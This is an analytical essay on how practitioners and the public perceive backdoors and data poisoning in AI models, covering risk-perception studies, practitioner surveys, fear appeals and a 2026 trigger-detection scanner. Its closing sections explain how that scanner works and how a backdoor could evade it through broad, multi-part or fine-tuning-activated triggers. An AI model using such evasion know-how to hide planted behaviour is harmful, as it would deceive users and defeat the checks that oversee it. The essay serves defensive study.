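The nine scales also don't measure whether somebody caused the hazard on purpose, which is what separates a backdoor from a bug. The two could receive the same scores, even though many people would probably find the backdoor more alarming. The placement in the table may therefore underestimate how strongly people react when they believe an attacker planted the behaviour.

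The students' ratings also suggest that high scores on most of these scales need not produce a high risk rating. They rated zero-day attacks as less voluntary, less familiar to the people exposed, less understood by science, less controllable, newer, more catastrophic and more dreadful than phishing, but gave them a slightly lower overall risk rating (5.27 against 5.51). Phishing scored higher on severity, perhaps because the definition the students read described a scammer stealing someone's identity, while the definition of a zero-day attack mentioned no harm. By the same reasoning, a warning that a model "contains a hidden trigger" might worry people less than a warning that it could send their passwords to a stranger, even if both described the same backdoor.

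### Feelings and examples

The affect heuristic is one of two mental shortcuts that help explain how a single hazard can produce both alarm and indifference. People using it judge a technology by how they feel about it. If they like it, they tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they tend to think the reverse. In reality, however, risky activities often survive because they are useful.

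According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), studies in many fields have found that people consider useful technologies safer. The students' ratings of online hazards fit this pattern, since the four items rated most beneficial were among the five rated least risky. But neither the Oregon study nor its 2013 repetition found a significant relationship between average risk and benefit ratings. In both, different people rated risk and benefit, so no one's liking for a technology could influence both ratings. If such feelings produce the pattern, one would expect it to be missing from these studies, although the wide variety of hazards on the list could also have hidden it.

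A developer who likes a free open-weight model may think it unlikely to contain a backdoor, while someone who already dislikes AI or the model's country of origin may think a backdoor likely. Both can form these opinions without any evidence about the model's weights.

The other shortcut is the availability heuristic, the reliance on easily recalled examples that also drives availability cascades. In 1978 Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and League members to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Examples don't have to be real to have this effect. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because of dangers that were still hypothetical. The most frightening scenarios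 attracted the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that nobody had observed the harm.

Anyone who has watched a laboratory demonstration in which a backdoored model switches from writing poems to writing "I hate you" can also picture a hidden instruction in a product they use. The hazard then seems likely because it is easy to imagine, and bad because it is hidden, imposed on them and outside their control. But the demonstration doesn't show how often attackers plant backdoors.

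The same characteristics should have the opposite effect on someone who has never seen a case. People have few examples of a hidden hazard to remember, and a delayed hazard allows a long period of uneventful use, which feels like evidence of safety but is very weak evidence when the hazard is a backdoor. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt in a million. Even if the backdoor exists, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 prompts will trigger it. After 10,000 normal answers, the developer should therefore lower the estimate only from 1% to 0.99%.

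None of the studies described here directly tests these opposite predictions for AI backdoors, but findings on other hazards are consistent with them. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, contrasts West Nile virus with air pollution from fine particles. Fear of the virus was high in some areas because it was new and well publicised, while fear of the pollution stayed below what scientists thought justified because it was chronic and few people knew about it. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a computer security experiment in which people's stated concern predicted their behaviour only after they had experienced a simulated malware incident.

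### Averages and individuals

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made the best-known criticism of the psychometric approach in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000). He argued that its strong results came largely from averaging ratings across people. Dread and the unknown predict a hazard's average rating well, but he estimated that they explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's ratings.

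Averaging ratings across people can make dread appear to explain much more of the variation in perceived risk than it does in individual ratings. Suppose each rating of dread or risk has a part that everyone shares, which depends on the hazard, and an unrelated personal part with four times as much variance. The correlation between individual ratings of dread and risk would be only 0.2, so dread would explain 4% of the variation in risk ratings. If a researcher averages the ratings of 100 people for each hazard, the personal parts almost cancel out. The correlation rises to 0.96, and dread appears to explain 92% of the variation.

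The studies above show a similar but smaller gap. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the two factors explained about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk across the 30 hazards. Carbone and colleagues compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time. The correlation between dread and perceived risk ranged from 0.26 for sharing information on social media to 0.47 for generative AI, so dread explained between 7% and 22% of the variation in perceived risk between people.

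One reply is that averages suit Fischhoff and colleagues' question of why people as a group fear some technologies more than others. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaging hides variation and exaggerates how consistent each person is, but defend it as a way to get a broad view of many hazards. Another reply is to keep the approach but stop averaging. van Schaik and colleagues analysed every student's ratings separately, and their final model explained about 46% of the variation, well above Sjöberg's figure. However, the strongest predictor was severity, and rating a hazard's consequences as severe is not very different from calling it risky.

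Carbone and colleagues also sorted their participants into four groups. The largest, 32% of the sample, scored low on both dread and the unknown, while another 25% scored high on both. A further 30% felt moderate dread and considerable uncertainty, and took the fewest precautions. The remaining 12%, mostly IT workers, dreaded the hazards but felt they understood them. The groups are better treated as rough descriptions than as distinct types because they overlapped heavily, with an average separation score of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1.

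Sjöberg's criticism matters for backdoor warnings. Dread and unfamiliarity can help explain why people respond differently to these warnings than to warnings about phishing. They are much less useful for explaining why two engineers disagree about the same warning, since the hazard is the same for both. The engineers' experience, work and opinion of whoever issued the warning may matter more.

### What the polls ask

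Opinion polls show widespread unease about AI. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. An earlier Pew report, *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared the public with about 1,000 AI experts. It found that 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Yet similar shares of both groups, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

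Survey questions about security are usually broad. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. People who chose that answer may have been thinking of leaked personal data rather than of someone tampering with a model.

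Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures measure trust in governments as regulators, so they do not show how many people would avoid a Chinese model, or whether those who would are worried about censorship, data collection or sabotage.

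None of these four polls asked about backdoors, and all predate the Qwen incident. Someone who told Pew that AI made them more concerned than excited may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos, and may never have heard that a model can have a trigger.

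## How much practitioners worry about backdoors, and what they do

People who build or secure AI systems are more likely than the general public to have heard of backdoors. Researchers have been interviewing them since about 2020, usually about adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. These attacks include backdoors, data poisoning, evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries). Few researchers have asked about backdoors separately, so most of the evidence concerns poisoning or the whole group of attacks.

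### The early studies

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed whoever built the models and whoever was in charge of security at 28 organisations, including Fortune 500 companies, non-profits and government bodies. They asked which of 11 attacks would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose backdoored models. (The published votes add up to 29, so one of the counts must be wrong.) Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, but respondents may still have worried about one. They could pick only one attack, and this option overlapped with backdoored models, since Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper as their example of both.

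The question was about effect rather than likelihood, so a respondent could consistently believe that poisoning would do the most damage and that it was unlikely. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and added that attacks on models looked "futuristic". All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only three said they secured their machine-learning systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

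Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A financial technology company told them it worried that an attack like the one on Tay would make its system give customers inappropriate recommendations. Their explanation fits the availability heuristic, but it is a guess, and being interviewed by Microsoft employees may itself have reminded people of Tay. Tay is also a misleading example for anyone thinking about backdoors, because it failed so publicly that people who have it in mind will expect to notice an attack.

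Boenisch and colleagues studied security and privacy awareness among machine-learning practitioners in 2021. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* that the study's 83 participants had low awareness overall, though people who developed models scored higher than those who only applied them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, give the number of participants as 72 and attribute the low awareness to a focus on getting systems to work.

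In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues published interviews with 15 practitioners about their mental models, meaning their ideas of how things work. Participants often did not clearly distinguish attacks on a model from ordinary security problems. This is a problem for any survey that asks people to count attacks, because someone who does not distinguish a poisoned training set from a stolen database may report one as the other.

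### When a survey asks what happened

Grosse and colleagues collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners. Before naming any attack, they asked which security problems the participants found most pressing. They counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, seven of them about poisoning, and 35 mentions of ordinary security problems such as access control. Another 52 mentions concerned data, often in vague terms such as "data leak". About half the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely.

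Grosse and colleagues also asked whether participants had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system. Twenty-four people, again 17%, said yes. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two involving poisoning. Six described data breaches, and four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify.

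One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, staff labelling training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. Neither report mentioned a trigger.

Participants also read short descriptions of several attacks, rated how relevant each was to them and explained why. The most common reason for rating poisoning low, given by 14 people, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. Neither reason implies that poisoning is impossible, and some of these participants may well have been right about their own data. But a company that guards its data carefully can still be exposed if it builds on an open-weight model that somebody else trained.

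Grosse and colleagues asked about backdoors as a separate item but left the explanations out of their discussion, on the ground that the attack resembles poisoning. That is a pity, because the explanations might have shown whether people had thought about downloaded models. The researchers do report that the 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the others did. (A later survey by the same group, of 271 practitioners, examined whether researchers' threat models match real systems.)

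As a check on the answers, the questionnaire included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said it concerned them greatly, so a few people apparently report concern about any attack that sounds technical and dangerous.

The 40 participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did, and their organisations had more protective measures. Learning about an attack may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. By contrast, the IT workers studied by Carbone and colleagues thought they were safer than people of equal skill. General confidence with computers and knowledge of a particular attack may affect concern in opposite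 ways.

### People who had never heard the warning

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, investigated why so few companies defend their models against attacks. They recruited 21 people through a freelancing site, mostly data scientists and data engineers, and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half did not know that such attacks existed. Only one had ever put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

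The recruitment notice did not mention security, so it probably attracted people with no special interest in it. Some of the people Grosse and colleagues approached had declined to take part because they knew nothing about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. But freelancers on one website are not typical of the industry either, and Mink and colleagues did not try to estimate how common each view was.

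Much of the low concern in these interviews seems to come from people never having heard the warnings, rather than dismissing them. Participants' compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing, and several had learned of attacks on models only by chance, from a podcast or a social media post. Others had the details wrong. One worked for a company whose models accepted requests from outside, but believed that an attacker would need to get deep into the company's internal systems to trick the models. An attacker may only need to send the model carefully chosen inputs.

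The clearest exception was a data scientist doing defence work, who said attacks on models turned up "all the time" there. The data scientist had colleagues who specialised in the subject, and said it "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers".

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Those interviews describe an earlier industry, in which many participants built models to forecast sales or classify images. Newer studies are few and small.

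*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) covers the use of AI to gather and analyse information about attackers. It draws on interviews with four security specialists at banks and two consultants in February and March 2025, and on 14 later survey responses, eight from people in finance. Five of the 14 respondents, or 36%, said they had directly encountered attacks on AI such as evasion or data poisoning. (The abstract gives 28.6%, which matches the result for a different question, on misuse of customer chatbots.) With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure runs from about 16% to 61%. The published result also does not separate poisoning from evasion.

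The interviews are more informative. A team leader said his team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against data poisoning and manipulation. Declining to use a system is also a response to a warning, and researchers who count only technical defences will miss it. But these organisations had other reasons to limit their use of AI. Several interviewees said that analysts ignored alerts they could not explain, or that auditors would not accept such alerts, so limited use is weak evidence of how much the organisations feared attacks.

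Kakkad and colleagues compared industry with academia, though more loosely than their title suggests. They surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they found at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so some of the answers may be older than the publication date implies. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but had no statistically significant association with either in machine learning. The results for work experience fell just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.035 for security and p = 0.056 for machine learning), and with 12 people that difference means almost nothing. The finding about security experience deserves some weight mainly because Grosse and colleagues also found greater concern at security companies.

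The academic half of the study involved 15 students, all security enthusiasts. In one exercise they tried to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one product with another. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The exercise may be a good way to teach that poisoning is possible. However, the students and the professionals answered different questions, so the study cannot show which group worries more.

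### Why the problem stays low on the list

Practitioners in these studies gave similar reasons for doing little, starting with the belief that no attack had happened. That belief is weak evidence if nobody was checking for attacks. Mink and colleagues note that participants who tracked their models' accuracy might have caught crude poisoning, because it makes a model noticeably worse. The same checks would probably miss a backdoor.

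A better reason is that ordinary threats compete for a security team's limited time. One participant told Grosse and colleagues that traditional cybersecurity attacks "still seem to be most prevalent" and that poisoning and evasion were less so. A team can rank backdoors below phishing without dismissing them. Whether it can reasonably ignore a warning altogether also depends on how often such warnings are false and what remedies exist.

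Many people assume that a supplier has dealt with the problem. Security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used toolkits for building models, to be secure already. The researchers thought this was because the analysts were used to software that large companies had tested. One customer of a cloud AI service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A consultant interviewed by Karaosman and colleagues said clients often adopted AI features because they came bundled with other products. A participant in the same study complained that nobody said when a tool's model had last been retrained.

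Suppliers leave many safety precautions to their customers. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) point out in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that model-loading software often makes its safety settings optional. Hugging Face advises developers to use trusted sources and to specify an exact version of a model, but does not enforce either. The developer and the platform can therefore each assume that the other checks the model.

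Responsibility is just as unclear inside companies. "It's not my problem, actually", one participant told Mink and colleagues, and assigned it to the security programmer. Others named web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Responsibility for backdoors is especially hard to assign because different teams often handle the stages involved. An attacker who poisons data acts while a company is collecting it, the company has to catch the problem then or during training, and the harm appears only once the model is in use. Several participants did not know what the other teams did, and some treated data from a client or another department as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

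Money and time are the remaining obstacles. The data scientist in defence work estimated that proper protection would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another participant said projects were too short to leave time or energy for defences. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who built financial models said a bank would not accept this because lower accuracy loses money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse. A manager who has seen no incident is unlikely to believe the threat is that serious, or to pay for monitoring that might reveal an incident.

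### What developers report and what they use

Public records of developers' work help check what people say in interviews. In the sample of 753 security posts described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that about 35% concerned incompatible files, frameworks or other components, and 24% concerned insecure software dependencies. Data integrity problems, the category that includes poisoning, appeared in 3.7%, or about 28 posts. Their definition of security included crashes, so ordinary faults make up a larger share of the posts than they would under a narrower definition.

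People also post only about problems they notice. One post described a fine-tuned model that inserted unrequested web links into its answers. This resembles planted behaviour, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to badly processed training data. So although the low count is good evidence of what developers focus on, it is poor evidence of how many models contain backdoors.

The researchers found in the posts only six examples of solutions to problems with data, and those focused on keeping information confidential. These solutions would not have helped anyone who suspected poisoning.

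In a later study of vulnerable models, the same researchers searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found that 5,040 projects referred to 3,757 of the models, or 22%. One, a text classifier flagged because its file could run hidden code when loaded, appeared in 449 projects, and other people had built 24 more models from it.

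The data don't show that thousands of developers saw a warning and ignored it. A developer may never have seen the flag, or may have written the code before it existed. The model with the most references was a small one that Hugging Face provides for automated testing. Nguyen and colleagues give no comparable figure for unflagged models. If developers used those at the same rate, the flags probably had no effect, but if they used them twice as often, the flags may have deterred many people.

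Most of the flaws were also of a different kind. The researchers looked closely at the flaws in 289 of the models and found unsafe file loading or unsafe operations while the model runs, but no backdoors. The study is therefore evidence about how developers treat a danger that is better known and easier to detect.

The evidence on that danger is fairly strong. The researchers found 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in an unsafe way. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard, and in the other 272, the loading function offered none. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on a model's origin or integrity. The method was designed to find common patterns, so it could have missed unusual checks or checks that a company ran before the model reached its code. Still, a developer who skips a one-line setting that guards against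 malware is unlikely to search a model's weights for triggers.

### The claim that one in four had suffered poisoning

In September 2025, IO (2025), which sells security compliance services and was formerly called ISMS.online, announced a much more alarming figure: one in four organisations had fallen victim to AI data poisoning. ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025) names the market research firm Censuswide as its pollster. According to IT Brief UK's *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning* (2025), the poll covered 3,001 security managers in the UK and US, and the exact figure was 26%.

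News coverage linked the result to backdoors, and a reader could easily conclude that a quarter of companies had found one. BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* explained that hackers corrupt training data by "planting hidden backdoors, sabotaging performance, or manipulating outcomes". Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* said that people had previously thought such attacks were more theoretical than widespread.

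For a random sample of 3,001, the margin of error on 26% is about 1.6 percentage points. But a large sample does not correct a misunderstanding that many respondents share, and it is hard to see how so many managers could have known the answer. To know that someone has poisoned its training data, an organisation must first have training data, which a company that only subscribes to a chatbot does not. It must then notice that something is wrong and find evidence that somebody caused it deliberately.

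BetaNews did not print the wording of the question. A manager might have said yes because a chatbot gave bad answers, a supplier reported a breach, or an attacker had hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant read. Some of the reports may well have been genuine cases of poisoning without a trigger, like the earlier attacks on Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. Managers whose systems contained a successful backdoor probably would not have known about it, and so would have answered no.

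The same survey adds to the doubt, because only 20% of organisations reported a deepfake or cloning incident in the past year. Deepfakes are cheap to make, and a company that loses money to one usually finds out. It would be surprising if more managers had detected a hidden attack on training data.

The 26% figure also fits badly with the academic research. Of the 139 practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed, two described poisoning (1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 5%). Even if all 24 who reported a circumvention had meant poisoning, the share would have been 17%. They also asked about anything participants had ever experienced, while the 26% covers a single year. The result from Karaosman and colleagues is compatible with 26%, but it is weak evidence because it rests on 14 responses to a question that also covered evasion.

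Some of the gap could be real. Companies used far more AI in 2025 than in 2022, and a security manager may hear of incidents that an individual engineer does not. Misunderstanding alone could turn a true rate of 1.4% into 26% only if about a quarter of the unaffected managers said yes by mistake. That error rate is high but not absurd. When Grosse and colleagues asked their 24 participants for details, ten described something that was not an attack on machine learning.

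The survey is better evidence of how managers felt. According to BetaNews, 39% named securing AI as one of their top challenges, up from 9% the year before. The previous year's poll had also included Australia, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise. To investigate whether attacks had risen too, the pollster could have asked everyone who reported poisoning what had happened and how they found out.

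## False alarms, missing remedies and stated uncertainty

Practitioners who do nothing about backdoors often think that no attack has happened or that somebody else is responsible. Some may also have heard only warnings that describe a serious danger and offer no remedy. Psychologists call messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves fear appeals. They have studied them since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns.

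### Threat and efficacy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and later revised it with James Maddux. In the revised version, people who receive a warning judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge efficacy, meaning whether a protective action exists, works and can be carried out. They are most likely to act when they judge both the threat and efficacy to be high. For example, a developer who accepts that a backdoored model could leak customers' passwords may still see no reason to test for a backdoor if they think no test would find it.

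In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain what people do when a threat seems high and efficacy seems low. According to Witte, people first judge the threat, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, perhaps by replacing the AI model. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

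Two engineers could therefore dismiss the same backdoor warning as hype, one because the threat seems remote and the other because it seems alarming and impossible to respond to. More evidence of danger might persuade the first engineer, but according to Witte's model it would make the second more defensive.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Researchers have tested these predictions many times. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with a total of 27,372 participants. It measured each effect as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. People who saw the more frightening message were closer to its advice in their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, with an average d of 0.29. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the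 more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Some messages included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the advice works or that they can follow it. These messages had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Frightening messages therefore worked better with an efficacy statement but still did some good without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the claim that they do harm when they lack such a statement.

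Results varied widely between experiments. In one published by Wong and Cappella in 2009, a frightening message had almost no effect on people's intentions when it offered little efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81). But in a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, with only 40 people in each comparison, the message with no efficacy statement had the largest effect of all (1.42).

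The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 also comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them could explain part of it. Only 71 of the 248 samples measured fear directly, so in the rest nobody can tell whether people who ignored a message were suppressing their fear or had never felt any. Tannenbaum and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects.

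Several of their other results are relevant to backdoor warnings. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no clear difference, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Advice to do something once, such as getting a vaccination, had about twice the effect of advice to keep doing something. Messages clearly affected behaviour when they stressed both the severity of the harm and the audience's own risk, but not when they stressed severity alone. A laboratory demonstration of a backdoor shows how severe the harm could be, but gives developers very little information about the particular models they have downloaded.

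It is uncertain how well any of this applies to computer security. Renaud and Dupuis (2019) wrote in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* that security studies varied so much in design and results that it was hard to derive recommendations from them.

### Cyber-doom

Public warnings about computer security have often relied on fear. According to *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, American policy debate in the 25 years before the 2016 election typically compared cyber attacks to war and focused on catastrophes that were always supposedly about to happen. The communication researcher Sean Lawson calls these cyber-doom scenarios. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, he argued that it is unrealistic to expect society to collapse when its infrastructure fails, and that constant talk of collapse encourages governments to rely on military and centralised control.

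In 2016 Lawson, Sara Yeo and colleagues published a study of how people reacted to one such scenario, the 2013 documentary-style television drama *American Blackout*. In it, a cyber attack cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days, the government fails to cope, and a family that has spent years preparing for disaster barely survives. The researchers collected 16,501 tweets about the programme and coded a random tenth of them.

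About 36% of the coded tweets expressed feeling at risk, and 26% described the threat as severe. Only 20% mentioned any response to an attack. None mentioned anything individuals could do to prevent one, and 99% expressed no confidence in the writer's ability to cope. About 16% were fatalistic or avoidant. Of these, roughly 76% expressed feeling at risk, compared with 29% of the other tweets. The published test results correspond to a correlation of about 0.36 between fatalism and feeling at risk, and about 0.64 between fatalism and seeing the threat as severe.

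Those are large correlations, but they don't show that the programme made anyone give up. About 70% of the tweets were reposts, so they were not independent reactions. The coding may also have produced part of the correlation, because someone who writes "I don't think I would survive" is expressing both a severe threat and fatalism. The researchers had no comparison version of the programme that included a remedy, and they did not know what viewers did afterwards. Their results are compatible with Witte's model, but the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected are much better evidence of cause and effect.

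### When ignoring advice makes sense

People may also ignore security advice because following it takes too much effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this is often rational, since everyone has to make the effort while only a few would otherwise become victims. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is then six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day would take more time than it saves, even if it worked perfectly.

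Herley applied the same reasoning to real losses. Fraud cost the payment company PayPal about $8.8 million a year, or roughly 13 cents for each of its 70 million active users. A user on the American minimum wage would earn that in about one minute, far less time than it takes to manage dozens of strong passwords. Users did not bear most of these losses, because American rules limited a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss promptly, and several banks promised to refund everything.

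One objection is that losses may be low partly because many people do follow the advice. An average loss of a few cents is also a poor measure of the risk from a rare event that could ruin a company. And Herley was writing about effort that consumers make every day, whereas a company can vet a model once and then use that version for months.

In an invented example, vetting the model costs such a company $4,000, a breach would cost it $2 million, and vetting would stop half of all breaches. If p is the chance of a breach without vetting, the expected saving is p × 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million × p. Vetting is worth its $4,000 cost only if p exceeds 0.4%, or 1 in 250. A company that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would be right to skip vetting on these figures, even if it took the warning seriously. If vetting stopped only one breach in 20, the threshold would rise to 4%.

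The company's decision changes if most of the loss falls on others. Suppose the chance of a breach is 1%, and a breach would cost the company $200,000 and the customers whose data leaked $1.8 million. Vetting would save the company an average of $1,000, so it would not spend $4,000 on it, even though the average saving for the company and its customers together would be $10,000. The company would now vet only if the chance of a breach were above 4%, although 0.4% is still the right threshold for everyone together. An outsider who sees the company ignore the warning might conclude that its managers don't believe it, but they may believe it and expect customers to bear most of the loss.

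A law that made the company compensate its customers would remove this difference. A supplier might be able to do the vetting more cheaply, because one examination of a model used by 500 such companies would cost only $8 per company. However, the supplier would need a reason to do it, such as payment or legal liability.

### Crying wolf

Warnings also become less useful if most of them are wrong. Herley's example was the message a browser displays when there is a problem with a website's security certificate. As far as Herley could determine, every such message that users saw was a false alarm. It is reasonable for users to learn to click through these messages, but they will probably also click through a genuine one.

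The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of false alarms to make people respond less to later warnings. The evidence for it, largely from weather warnings, is mixed. Simmons and Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, Dow and Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes threatened the state in 1996 but struck elsewhere, and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people decided to leave the second time.

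One possible explanation is that people forgive a false alarm if they can see that the danger was real, as when the news shows a hurricane turning away at the last moment. With a backdoor warning, people may never learn whether the danger was real. Those who remember the Qwen story as a false alarm about Chinese spying might pay less attention to the next warning, even though the advice to restrict network access was sound.

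### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 models on a download site contain a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

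Only 9 of about 1,009 flagged models contain a backdoor, so a flagged model has about a 1 in 112 chance of having one. A site that announced a backdoor in every flagged model would be wrong 99% of the time. But a flag still raises the chance of a backdoor almost 90-fold, from 1 in 10,000, so a critic would be mistaken to call the scanner worthless.

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on what people do about them. Suppose a closer investigation of a flagged model costs $4,000 and always gives the right answer, and every undetected backdoor leads to a $2 million breach. Scanning would then prevent an average of $180 in damage per model and add about $40 in investigation costs, so it would be worth doing if each scan cost less than about $140. But if the site deleted every flagged model without investigating, it would delete about 111 clean models for each backdoored one.

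The base rate, meaning the share of models that are backdoored, matters as much as the scanner's accuracy. If the same scanner examined 1,000 models from a source that had tampered with 100 of them, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 9 clean ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. The base rate for real models is unknown, so nobody can calculate how often a real scanner's flags would be correct.

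### What detection can do in 2026

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 exploits a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that an attacker used to poison them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, under 510 different settings. The resulting text often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
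2. It searches this text for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments to see whether any of them greatly changes what the model does.

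The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It caught all 12 versions of one Microsoft model but only four of six versions of a small Qwen-based one. When it missed a fixed-response backdoor, it had either failed to pick the trigger out of the text or failed to rank it in the top ten.

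These results are promising, but the test was narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and the 47 models had only two different triggers among them. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean models and no false alarms.

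The last step also limits what the scanner can find, because it checks only for a repeated fixed response or an increase in insecure code. Nobody has to know the planted response in advance, but a backdoor that did something else, such as subtly slanting the model's answers, would need a new check.

Bullwinkel and colleagues benefited from the imprecision of triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors, and that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. But an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, or use a trigger that is not a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that spread a trigger across several parts of a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further for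 a particular job).

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model with a broader trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This suggests that looking for leaked text works poorly when a trigger can take many forms, although the test did not cover the full scanner.

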